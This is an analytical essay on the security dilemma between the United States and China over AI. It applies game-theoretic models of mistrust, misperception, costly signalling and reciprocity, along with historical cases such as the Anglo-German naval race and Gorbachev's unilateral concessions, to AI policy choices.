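In Kydd's model, states see each other's buildups correctly and are unsure only of the reasons for them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, added the possibility that a government sees a peaceful act as hostile. They define mistrust as uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, and misperception as imperfect observation of what it has done. A misunderstanding occurs when a government does not know how its rival has perceived the government's past actions, or how much the rival now trusts it.

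Mistrust alone can cause conflict. Their simplest model is a stag hunt in which some states are "bad", meaning always hostile. A normal state gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict and g, which is less than 1, from being hostile to a peaceful rival. If it is peaceful towards a hostile rival, it loses l. Peace is possible only if each side puts the chance that the other is bad no higher than

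(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the limit is one third, and both governments have to be below it. A state that everyone knows to be peaceful will still end up in conflict if it mistrusts its rival, because the rival can foresee that the state will act on its mistrust.

Misperception can destroy trust that was initially adequate. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is bad, and knows that it mistakes peaceful acts for hostile ones 5 per cent of the time. One apparently hostile act should raise its estimate to 69 per cent. If it makes this mistake only 1 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 92 per cent. Better intelligence therefore produces fewer false alarms, but each one does more damage because the government has less reason to doubt it.

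Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the states meet repeatedly, taking turns to move first. Two normal states eventually settle into peace if both can see when a misperception has occurred. A state that knows its rival has misread it can excuse the hostile reply and keep behaving peacefully until the rival reads it correctly.

When misperceptions are private, a single error at the start can cause permanent conflict. One state acts peacefully, but its rival sees a hostile act and is hostile on its next turn. The first state does not know about the error, so the hostility looks unprovoked and it becomes hostile in return, which the rival takes as confirmation. This happens only if misperceptions are rare enough for each side to take apparent hostility seriously. In the model, governments care only about the present round. Real governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more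 reason to risk a peaceful move to see how the rival responds, so permanent conflict is probably less likely than the model implies.

If governments remember only the latest exchange, conflict comes and goes. After enough rounds, leaders realise the conflict could easily have begun by accident and so proves little about the other side, and they try peace again. With the numbers used above, they would try peace every third round if misperceptions happened 5 per cent of the time, but only every twelfth round at 1 per cent.

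This led Acemoglu and Wolitzky to dispute one of Kydd's conclusions. Kydd argued that tragic spirals between security seekers should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. They agree that this holds for a single encounter. But when states with short memories meet repeatedly, rarer errors start fewer conflicts and each conflict lasts longer, so the share of time spent in conflict never falls to zero. Which conclusion fits Washington and Beijing depends largely on how well each remembers how their disputes began, and even governments with large archives may remember this differently. At a security conference in 2022, for example, the American defence secretary said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed and that China's had, while the Chinese defence minister blamed Taiwan's independence movement and outside forces for altering the status quo.

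Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misperception is more likely where military actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations. A failing AI system can also look like an attack, as Xiao warned. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) proposed a narrow crisis channel for the two governments to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this would turn private misperceptions into shared ones, which are far less dangerous. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026 could serve this purpose if both sides use it quickly and honestly.

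### Jervis's four worlds

In the Bayes example, the conclusion depended on how likely a peaceful state was to build the same thing as an aggressive one. Jervis proposed two variables that help determine this: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Defence has the advantage when it is easier to hold territory than to take it. Jervis divided this into questions of spending and timing. If a state can offset each extra dollar of a rival's offensive forces with less than a dollar of defences, each reaction is smaller than the last and an arms race tends to fade out. If a state is better off absorbing an attack than striking first, it can wait during a crisis. European leaders before 1914 believed that attack had the advantage, largely because Bismarck's wars had been quick and cheap, so they bought arms, sought allies in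 advance and planned to strike early. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

If observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, states that only want security can identify each other and get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, reasoned this way in January 1939 when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right, but Jervis warned that such inferences often fail because states underestimate how much they threaten others.

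Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Observers cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | The safest world: states can protect themselves without alarming others | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly safe |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression may succeed | The most dangerous world: peaceful states have to arm like aggressors |

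States can sometimes move between these worlds by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each navy remained strong close to its own coast but became weaker far from home, where it would be attacking. The arrangement lasted into the 1930s, until Japanese leaders wanted more than security.

Even a state that wants only security may buy offensive arms. Glaser gave several reasons: attack may have a very large advantage over defense, the state may have promised to defend distant allies, it may need to retake territory lost early in a war, or it may hope to deter an attack by threatening to counterattack. The United States has promised to defend allies close to China, so Chinese analysts will always find American forces that could attack, whatever Washington intends.

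Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this approach and argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If so, it matters little which world they are in. And if all great powers compete, a rival's buildup is very weak evidence of bad intentions. But contrary to Rosato's view, the Pacific agreement of 1922 suggests that the kind of weapon does matter to great powers, at least for a time.

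### Where AI capabilities belong

Patching software is the AI-assisted activity that comes closest to being purely defensive. A repaired power grid is harder to attack and cannot be used to attack anyone. Repairs to open-source software, which Brundage and Werner wanted the US government to fund, also protect rivals that use it. A state that spends heavily on this work gives others little reason for alarm.

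A model that can search software for flaws produces the same list whether its owner intends to repair them or exploit them, and outsiders can't see which ones the owner has kept secret. The attack-code tests that British and American officials ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026 measured a skill that defenders also need. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends mostly on speed. A defender who finds a flaw first can release a patch, but the patch removes the flaw everywhere only if the owners of all the affected machines install it. Until they do, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

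Missile defences can be purely defensive in design and still threaten a rival. Nuclear powers are safe from each other because each could retaliate after being attacked. A state that can shoot down most of the missiles its rival has left after an attack might be tempted to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024) describes as essentially a ban on defences that would have threatened the ability to retaliate. AI could revive the problem even without new interceptors. An American official could honestly describe an AI reconnaissance system as early warning, but Qi warns that better reconnaissance could allow the stronger side to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

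Cyber defence can look threatening for the same reason. If a government makes its own networks nearly impenetrable while keeping its tools for attacking others, its rival is less able to hit back. Defensive work reassures a rival most when it protects the rival too.

General-purpose models are the hardest case, and they fit the right-hand column of the table whether offense or defense has the advantage. The same model can write a tax program, plan logistics or help design a weapon. Jervis expected states to get warning of an attack because offensive weapons take time to develop and deploy. But a government that already runs a strong general model can put it to a new use without building anything visible to satellites.

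Before analysts can tell attack from defence, they have to tell military uses of AI from civilian ones, the problem Vaynman and Volpe described. So much of the economy depends on AI that a government could hardly give up AI that could serve either purpose just to look harmless. A security seeker will therefore build almost as much as an expansionist, which brings the Bayes example close to its 51 per cent version. So analysts should infer little about China's aims from the number of its data centres, and rather more from specialised systems that would be of little use to a country that only wanted to protect itself.

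States still have good reason to favour defensive AI. A state that has to spend money on security anyway can choose the projects that frighten its rival least, such as repairing shared software, protecting hospitals and power stations, and detecting dangerous pathogens. These have value even if the rival turns out to be hostile. The main objection is that money spent on defensive AI also pays for chips, researchers and general skill that the state can later use for attack. Publishing the repairs would partly answer this objection, because others could check that they work. But it would not remove the suspicion that the government had kept other flaws secret, and no government is likely to let a rival search its files to check.

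Qi doubts that the security dilemma fully describes the military competition. In Qi's account, both countries hope that the new technology will change the balance in their favour, so neither merely wants to preserve the status quo. This is a notable admission from a scholar at Peking University, because Chinese officials say they do not seek an AI arms race. If Qi is right, each side's suspicion of the other is partly correct, and choosing more defensive projects would remove only some of it.

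### How Americans and Chinese read each other's moves

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. In both countries, they found evidence that people see their own side's actions as defensive and fail to realise how those actions look to the other side, which is the thinking behind the security dilemma. The pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

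They also tested the usual remedy of asking people to consider the other side's point of view. This significantly changed which policies people preferred, but often made them favour escalation. That makes sense if thinking hard about a rival's position leads people to conclude that the rival has threatening goals. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese habits of judgement, also warns that perspective-taking carries risks.

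*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalysed survey and experimental data from the two countries and reached a contrary result. Perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though very little of this effect came from changes in how people perceived the security dilemma. Nationalism was the more consistent influence, and made people more hawkish. Both results could be right if taking the rival's perspective calms some people and alarms others. Either way, a government would be unwise to rely on empathy to stop a spiral.

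Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested Jervis's second variable more directly. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023, and asked some people to consider that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. They asked others to consider trade ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The experiment suggests that a government which chooses defensive AI projects cannot expect the other country's public to notice or care. It does not refute Jervis, because a sentence in a survey is a weak substitute for years of watching a rival buy only defensive weapons.

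Kertzer's other research gives some reason to doubt that officials, who decide how to answer a buildup, judge it more carefully than ordinary people do. An analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between elites and the public. Three large experiments found groups as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. A cabinet may therefore become frightened, and later calm down, more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

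Governments also give their rivals evidence without meaning to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, whose nationalist programmes were meant for listeners in Serbia. People in these villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists, and the villages had more anti-Serbian graffiti. American speeches about winning the AI race are mostly aimed at American voters, but Chinese officials can hear them too.

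### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 Germany passed a law to build a fleet of 19 battleships, and two years later it doubled the target to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet that could do enough damage to the Royal Navy, even without matching it, that Britain would give way in disputes rather than risk a battle.

Britain intensified the naval race in 1906 with HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began building ships of the same kind, and in 1908 it increased the pace to four large ships a year. Early in 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. Ministers argued over whether to order four ships or six, and eventually ordered eight. The German acceleration they feared did not happen. By the outbreak of war in 1914 Britain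 had about 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany about 17.

Each side had some reason to be afraid. Britain imported much of its food and could not survive a blockade. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour before it was ready, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had in fact suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who rejected the idea. German attempts at reassurance sometimes backfired. Kydd recalls an interview with the *Daily Telegraph* in which Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed that Germany was building its navy against Japan. Hardly anyone in Britain believed him, and relations got worse.

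In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted one too, but Germany was already preparing a new navy bill that would add three battleships and keep more of the fleet ready for action all year. Haldane wanted Germany to drop or sharply reduce the increase. The Germans offered to delay some of the ships if Britain promised to stay neutral in any continental war involving Germany. The British would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

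Neither government could accept the other's demands. Britain feared that promising neutrality would leave France at Germany's mercy and destroy Britain's friendships with France and Russia. Tirpitz and the Kaiser would not give up the bill in return for a promise that Britain might stay out of a war only if Germany had not started it. The talks failed and Germany passed the bill. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in the new battleships and build two for every one that Germany added to its existing plan. He also proposed that both sides pause building for a year, but Germany did not accept.

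Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later gave an account that fits the spiral model. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise it, each side took the other's arms purchases before 1914 as hostile acts, which led to an intensifying race and a web of alliances. The scare of 1909 supports his account, since Britain ordered extra ships in response to a speed-up in German shipbuilding that was not happening.

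But the naval race was mainly a conflict of aims. Germany already had the strongest army in Europe, and it built battleships suited to fighting in the North Sea, close to Britain, rather than to protecting distant colonies. If Germany had wanted only security, it would have been much less likely to build such a fleet, so the British were right to treat the fleet as strong evidence that it wanted more. Better information would have prevented the scare of 1909, but it would not have saved Haldane's mission. By 1912 each government understood fairly well what the other wanted. Germany wanted a free hand on the Continent, and Britain would not give it one in exchange for fewer German battleships.

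## How an offer of cooperation becomes believable

Haldane's 1912 mission failed because Britain and Germany wanted incompatible things. Two states that want only security have no such conflict, but neither can prove its good intentions by announcing them, since an expansionist state would make the same announcement.

Rivals can sometimes learn from what they say to each other. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, compares governments to people applying for a job. Applicants who want a higher salary will exaggerate their experience, so an employer learns little from what they say. But if the job is flying an aeroplane, inexperienced applicants have good reason to tell the truth, because they would be on board when it crashed. Threats can be informative for a similar reason. A threat may provoke the other side into arming or looking for allies, so a government that is bluffing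 has a reason to keep quiet. In 1876 Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. From then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Friendly messages rarely risk provoking the other side, and if Beijing believes an American assurance, Washington benefits whether or not it was sincere.

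### The price of a believable offer

To make its offer believable, a peaceful government has to do something that an expansionist one would not copy. The act must require giving up less than a peaceful government would gain from being trusted, but more than an expansionist would gain. Suppose trust is worth 6 to a peaceful government, which could then spend less on arms, and 4 to an expansionist, which would go on arming anyway. Both would give up 3 to be trusted, and neither would give up 7. Only the peaceful government would give up 5, so a gesture that required this would identify it as peaceful.

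These numbers are based on the assumption that trust is worth less to the expansionist than to the security seeker, which is often false. If the expansionist could use its rival's trust to prepare a surprise attack, trust might be worth 9 to it, and any sacrifice large enough to deter it from making the gesture would also deter the security seeker. The gesture then has to be a greater sacrifice for the expansionist than for the security seeker. Giving up assault troops and bridging equipment meets this condition because a state needs them mainly to invade.

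Much of the expected loss from a cooperative gesture comes from the risk that the rival will exploit it. A capability track reduces that expected loss, since a strong state loses less when a rival exploits its gesture. Suppose a gesture carries a guaranteed loss of 1 and a 60 per cent chance that the rival will exploit it and cause a further loss. The table shows who would make the gesture if trust is again worth 6 to a security seeker and 4 to an expansionist.

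| Loss if the rival exploits the gesture | Expected price | Who makes the gesture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (weak state) | 7 | Nobody |
| 7 (stronger state) | 5.2 | Only a security seeker |
| 4 (very strong state) | 3.4 | Both |

Strength helps a state make believable offers of cooperation, but only up to a point. A weak state does not dare make such an offer even if it is peaceful, while a very strong state can make one so safely that its rival learns nothing about its intentions. Defenders of building capability while seeking cooperation are right that a state able to survive betrayal can safely make offers, but that safety also gives its rival less reason to be persuaded by them.

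The rival also sees the buildup. In the earlier example, an American military AI programme raised Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington was expansionist from 50 to 61 per cent. If Washington then makes an offer that a security seeker would make with probability 0.8 and an expansionist with probability 0.3, Beijing's estimate should fall to 37 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if there had been no programme. But if the programme has made the offer so safe that an expansionist would make it with probability 0.7, the estimate falls only to 58 per cent, and the programme and offer together leave Beijing more suspicious than it was at the start.

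### Kydd's reassurance model

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out when costly signals can build trust, and he developed the theory in a 2005 book. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the model, two states deal with each other twice, usually first over a smaller matter and then over the main one.

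In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) give security seekers the payoffs of a stag hunt and expansionists those of a prisoner's dilemma, with each number 2 lower than in the earlier tables. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while an expansionist gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its rival. Either type gets 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if its rival exploits it. The model multiplies all these payoffs in the opening round by *a*, the importance of the opening issue relative to the main one. Trust, *t*, is the probability each side assigns to the other being a security seeker.

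As before, a security seeker playing a single round cooperates only if *t* is at least one half. With two rounds, it can use the first as a test and cooperate on the main issue only with a state that cooperated in the first. An expansionist can exploit its rival immediately, for an expected payoff of 2*at* and nothing later. Or it can pretend to be peaceful, for an expected payoff of *a*(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* when it betrays its rival on the main issue. It has no reason to pretend if *a* is at least 2*t*.

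The opening issue must not be too important either, or a security seeker will be afraid to cooperate on it. Cooperating brings the security seeker an expected *a*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t*, and refusing brings *at*. When *t* is below one half, the test therefore separates the two types if

2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Some value of *a* always meets this condition, so Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other however little they initially trust each other. But the range of workable values shrinks quickly as *t* falls. If *t* is one third, the opening issue can be between two thirds and twice as important as the main one. If *t* is one tenth, it must be between 20 and 25 per cent as important. Sceptics such as Rosato call this a Goldilocks problem, and the arithmetic supports them more than Kydd's conclusion suggests, because no government can measure the importance of an arms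 cut that precisely, let alone a pause in AI development.

### How people respond to costly signals

Yoder and Haynes turned the model into a game and ran it at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, collecting 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. They paired players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile" by changing what the player could earn. In the main round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a partner, while a hostile player earned the reverse. Players knew only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The opening round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the main round. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

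As Kydd had predicted, cooperation in the opening round was a better sign of benign intent when that round was worth more. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the opening round when it was worth a fifth of the main one, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of benign players did best in the main round after an opening round of middling value.

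Benign pairs cooperated far less than theory predicted. They should always have cooperated in the main round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but across all levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent. Even when trust was high, it peaked at 54 per cent. When trust was low and stakes were middling, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

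Excessive pessimism explains part of the shortfall in cooperation. Benign players refused to cooperate in the opening round 43 per cent of the time, even when cooperating had the higher expected value. In one high-trust version, the expected value was 91 cents for cooperating and 65 cents for refusing. Players who refused also raised their trust less when their partner cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who had cooperated.

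Students playing for a dollar may be more careless than governments, but in the laboratory they also avoided many of the obstacles that governments face. They knew the exact odds and payoffs and saw every move correctly, and neither side was growing stronger. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to find it easier to reassure each other than the students did.

Governments also disagree about how costly a gesture is. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) challenged the assumption that everyone interprets a costly signal the same way, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most readily, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

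The same concession can reassure some people much more than others if they disagree about what an expansionist would do. Suppose an American hawk thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China is expansionist, and a dove thinks the chance is 30 per cent. China then makes a concession that both think a peaceful China would have an 80 per cent chance of making. The hawk suspects a trick and thinks an expansionist China would have a 75 per cent chance of making it, while the dove puts that chance at 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the hawk's estimate that China is expansionist falls to 79 per cent and the dove's to 10 per cent. A government that wants to reassure its rival has to persuade the hawks, and it may need to ask them in advance what they would find convincing.

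### Rising powers and hedging

States find it easier to convince rivals that they will fight than that they are peaceful, according to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026). Making a public threat does no harm to a leader who means it, because only a bluffer will have to back down. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including countries outside the dispute. Voters also tend to punish leaders more for abandoning threats than for abandoning promises of restraint.

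A rising power has a further difficulty in making its offers believable, because whatever it wants later, cooperating now discourages stronger states from holding it back while it grows. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but American observers knew that an expansionist China would have behaved in the same way. China later moved from "hide capabilities and bide time" to "striving for achievement", and pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea more openly. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes, 2019) considers a government that knows neither its rival's aims nor how far ahead the rival is looking. This uncertainty makes restraint harder to interpret, since a very patient expansionist might give up a lot today for a better chance to expand in twenty years.

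Bad behaviour by a rising power can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain kept its markets open, and the two quarrelled repeatedly over the western hemisphere. Britain could reasonably have expected worse to come, but once those disputes were settled in America's favour, the two countries' broader aims turned out to be largely compatible. Yoder thinks Chinese conduct in the South China Sea is similarly hard to interpret. China may want the area for its resources or out of national pride, which matter little to the United States, or to control shipping and strengthen its military position, which matter a great deal. An expansionist China would have good reason to claim that it was motivated by national pride.

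Hedging, which combines limited containment with engagement, can help to reveal a rising power's aims. Yoder (2019) models this in *Hedging for Better Bets*. Suppose an expansionist rising power could gain 5 by seizing something now, or 8 by behaving well until it is stronger. It will behave well, and the declining power will learn nothing about its aims. If the declining power slows the expansionist's rise regardless of how it behaves, and waiting is then worth only 4, the expansionist will take the 5 and reveal its aims. A security seeker does not want to seize anything, so it continues to cooperate, and its cooperation becomes better evidence of its aims. In Yoder's model, this evidence is good enough to dissuade the declining power from starting a preventive war, even when it expects to lose much of its relative power. Hedging also causes some needless competition between states whose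 aims are compatible.

A hedge reveals a rival's aims only if the containment continues when the rival behaves well. If Washington offers to lift its chip controls in return for good behaviour, China again has more to gain by waiting, so it will behave well whether it seeks security or expansion. The offer may still be worthwhile for the behaviour it secures, but Washington should not treat that behaviour as proof of peaceful aims. It therefore cannot use the same controls both to test China's intentions and to win concessions. Severe containment also hides a rival's aims, because it may frighten a state that seeks only security into arming as an expansionist would.

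Yoder mentions the opposite approach, in which a declining state withdraws from a region and watches what the rising power does with its new freedom. This could be highly informative, but the declining state might lose the region, a risk few American officials would take with Taiwan.

An expansionist can fake cooperation only if it knows what its rival would regard as cooperative. Haynes and Yoder show that when neither side knows this about the other, both have little reason to pretend and tend to pursue what they really want, so each can quickly learn the other's aims. *Offsetting Uncertainty* illustrates the argument with the split between China and the Soviet Union.

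It is sometimes unclear whether an act in AI policy is cooperative. Americans disagree about whether China's release of free models is a public service or a threat, so Beijing could hardly have designed the policy to please Washington. That makes it more likely that the policy reflects what China wants, though it may want a larger share of the market rather than goodwill. Washington could remove the ambiguity by publishing a list of acts it would accept as proof of good faith, but then an expansionist China would know what to do as well as a peaceful one would. The list would therefore have to consist of acts too damaging for an expansionist China to carry out.

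### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985 and soon began making concessions without waiting for American ones. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could easily go without testing for a while.

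Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Soviet Union gave up more with each extension, but officials in Washington had already decided that the moratorium was propaganda.

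Domestic reforms made a greater impression. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, allowed many more Jews to emigrate and relaxed censorship. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had affected some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Such reforms are less risky than arms cuts because a rival can do little to exploit them, but they are less direct evidence of peaceful intentions, since a government can become more liberal at home and remain aggressive abroad.

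In his 2005 book, Kydd treated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles as Gorbachev's first important costly signal. A larger, unilateral step followed on 7 December 1988, when Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and units equipped to cross rivers. NATO had long feared that these forces would lead a surprise attack. An expansionist Soviet Union would have lost much more by giving them up than one that wanted only to defend itself.

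Washington was slow to accept this evidence. In Moscow in May 1988, Ronald Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, began with a long policy review. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev's speech, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Bush did not offer Gorbachev a broad programme of economic cooperation until December 1989, more than four years after the test moratorium began. Reagan and Scowcroft had seen much the same evidence, so their disagreement supports Kertzer and colleagues' view that a signal's effect depends heavily on who receives it.

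Many scholars attribute Gorbachev's concessions to economic weakness. The Soviet economy was stagnating while the armed forces took a very large share of its output. If the country could no longer afford the Cold War, even an expansionist leader might have cut the army to save money and recover. The cuts would then have been poor evidence of peaceful aims, and Scowcroft's caution sensible. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argued instead that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

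Economic weakness explains well why Gorbachev wanted relief, but it does not explain all his concessions. Earlier leaders had kept their forces in place even as the economy slowed for years. A leader who wanted only temporary relief could have disbanded units inside the Soviet Union and left the tank divisions in East Germany. In 1989 Gorbachev also let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, which went far beyond saving money. Even without knowing his motives, NATO could be somewhat reassured, because fewer Soviet tanks in East Germany made a surprise attack harder.

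The case partly supports Kydd's theory. The steps that required greater sacrifice persuaded more people, as he would expect. But the small opening gesture failed, and Gorbachev succeeded only by making much larger ones for years with little immediate return. Most leaders would have given up sooner, or lost power before their rival was convinced.

### What could serve as a signal in AI

Technical talks are the easiest way for Washington and Beijing to learn about each other's AI programmes. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts that American officials cannot just take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a danger, but argues that a serious conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Officials whose laboratories have never tested whether a model can help design a pathogen would struggle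 to discuss how such tests go wrong. These conversations give useful evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of aims, because an expansionist government could also employ good safety researchers.

Sharing safety research also reveals little about a government's intentions, because the government benefits from sharing it whatever those intentions are. Each country gains when its rival's models are less likely to cause a disaster that crosses borders. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, and suggests that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt it. A government could also fake generosity by sharing old results and keeping its best methods to itself. Sheehan sees shared safety work as a matter of self-interest that does not depend on trust, which is a better reason for it than its value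 as a signal.

Opening data centres to a rival's inspectors would be riskier, but a security seeker has as much reason to fear theft or attack as an expansionist does, so the rival would learn little about which one it faces. It would learn more if its inspectors could check for something that mainly an expansionist would want to hide, such as work on finding a rival's nuclear submarines. Even then, a government could show the inspectors a harmless site and do the secret work at another or, in China's case, on chips rented abroad.

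Halting a large training run looks like the closest equivalent to Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States leads by six to seven months, so it would lose about 15 per cent of its lead if it halted for a month and China did not. A Chinese laboratory that expected to catch up by distilling American models would lose less by halting. Either country could cheat by halting a run that had already failed or was nearly finished, much as the Soviet Union stopped testing after completing a series. It could also move the work to another site. A rival could more easily confirm that an entire data centre had gone idle than that a single run had stopped, because the centre's power use and cooling would fall sharply. Even then, American companies own most of the leading data centres in the United States, so Beijing might attribute a halt to a business decision unless Washington had clearly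 ordered it.

Disclosing software flaws is more likely to distinguish a security-seeking government from an expansionist one. If an American AI model finds a serious flaw in software that Chinese power stations use, the US government can keep it for a future attack or report it so that the owners can repair it. A government planning an attack loses much more by reporting the flaw than a security-seeking one does, though even the latter loses something, since its intelligence agencies use such flaws to spy. Chinese engineers could confirm that the flaw was real without inspecting anything in the United States. An expansionist government could still report minor flaws and keep the most dangerous, so a single disclosure would prove little. A long series of serious disclosures would be harder to fake, especially if it included flaws that Chinese experts had already found and knew to be valuable.

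## How to answer a rival's moves when they are seen imperfectly

A government that builds AI while seeking cooperation will have to respond to its rival many times, often on poor evidence. It needs a rule for combining the two efforts, and the usual one is to cooperate at first, punish violations, and return to cooperation when the rival does. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The simplest program, tit for tat, won by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament, whose 62 entrants had all seen the first results (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, *Reciprocity in International Studies*, 2010).

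How quickly a program should retaliate depended on its opponents. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two violations in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second.

### How one error spreads

Axelrod's programs had accurate information about each other's moves, but tit for tat works badly when players misread those moves. In the example below, Washington and Beijing both play tit for tat, and in round 2 Washington mistakes a harmless Chinese act for a violation.

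| Round | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates, but Washington sees a violation |
| 3 | retaliates | cooperates |
| 4 | cooperates | retaliates |
| 5 | retaliates | cooperates |

The two governments keep taking turns retaliating, each believing it is only responding to the other. A second misreading may restore cooperation, or it may make both retaliate at once and keep doing so until another error occurs. In the long run all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each side cooperates only half the time, and the two do no better than if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

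Better intelligence delays this result but does not prevent it. If each side misreads a fraction e of the other's moves, the chance that it is cooperating after n rounds is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 per cent, that chance falls to 67 per cent after ten rounds and 56 per cent after 20. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it takes about 100 rounds to fall to 56 per cent.

### Generosity and contrition

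Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared ways to repair tit for tat in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A generous player lets some violations go unpunished, which breaks the chain of retaliation. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back, so both can cooperate again in the next round. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster against players that had.

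Exploiters also benefit from generosity. The table uses the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side. The second column assumes that two generous players each misread 5 per cent of moves. The last two columns show the results when a generous player meets an exploiter that arms in every round, with misreadings left out for simplicity.

| Share of violations forgiven | Cooperation between two generous players | Exploiter's average result | Generous player's average result |
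|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 76% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| One third | 92% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| One half | 95% | 3 | 1.5 |

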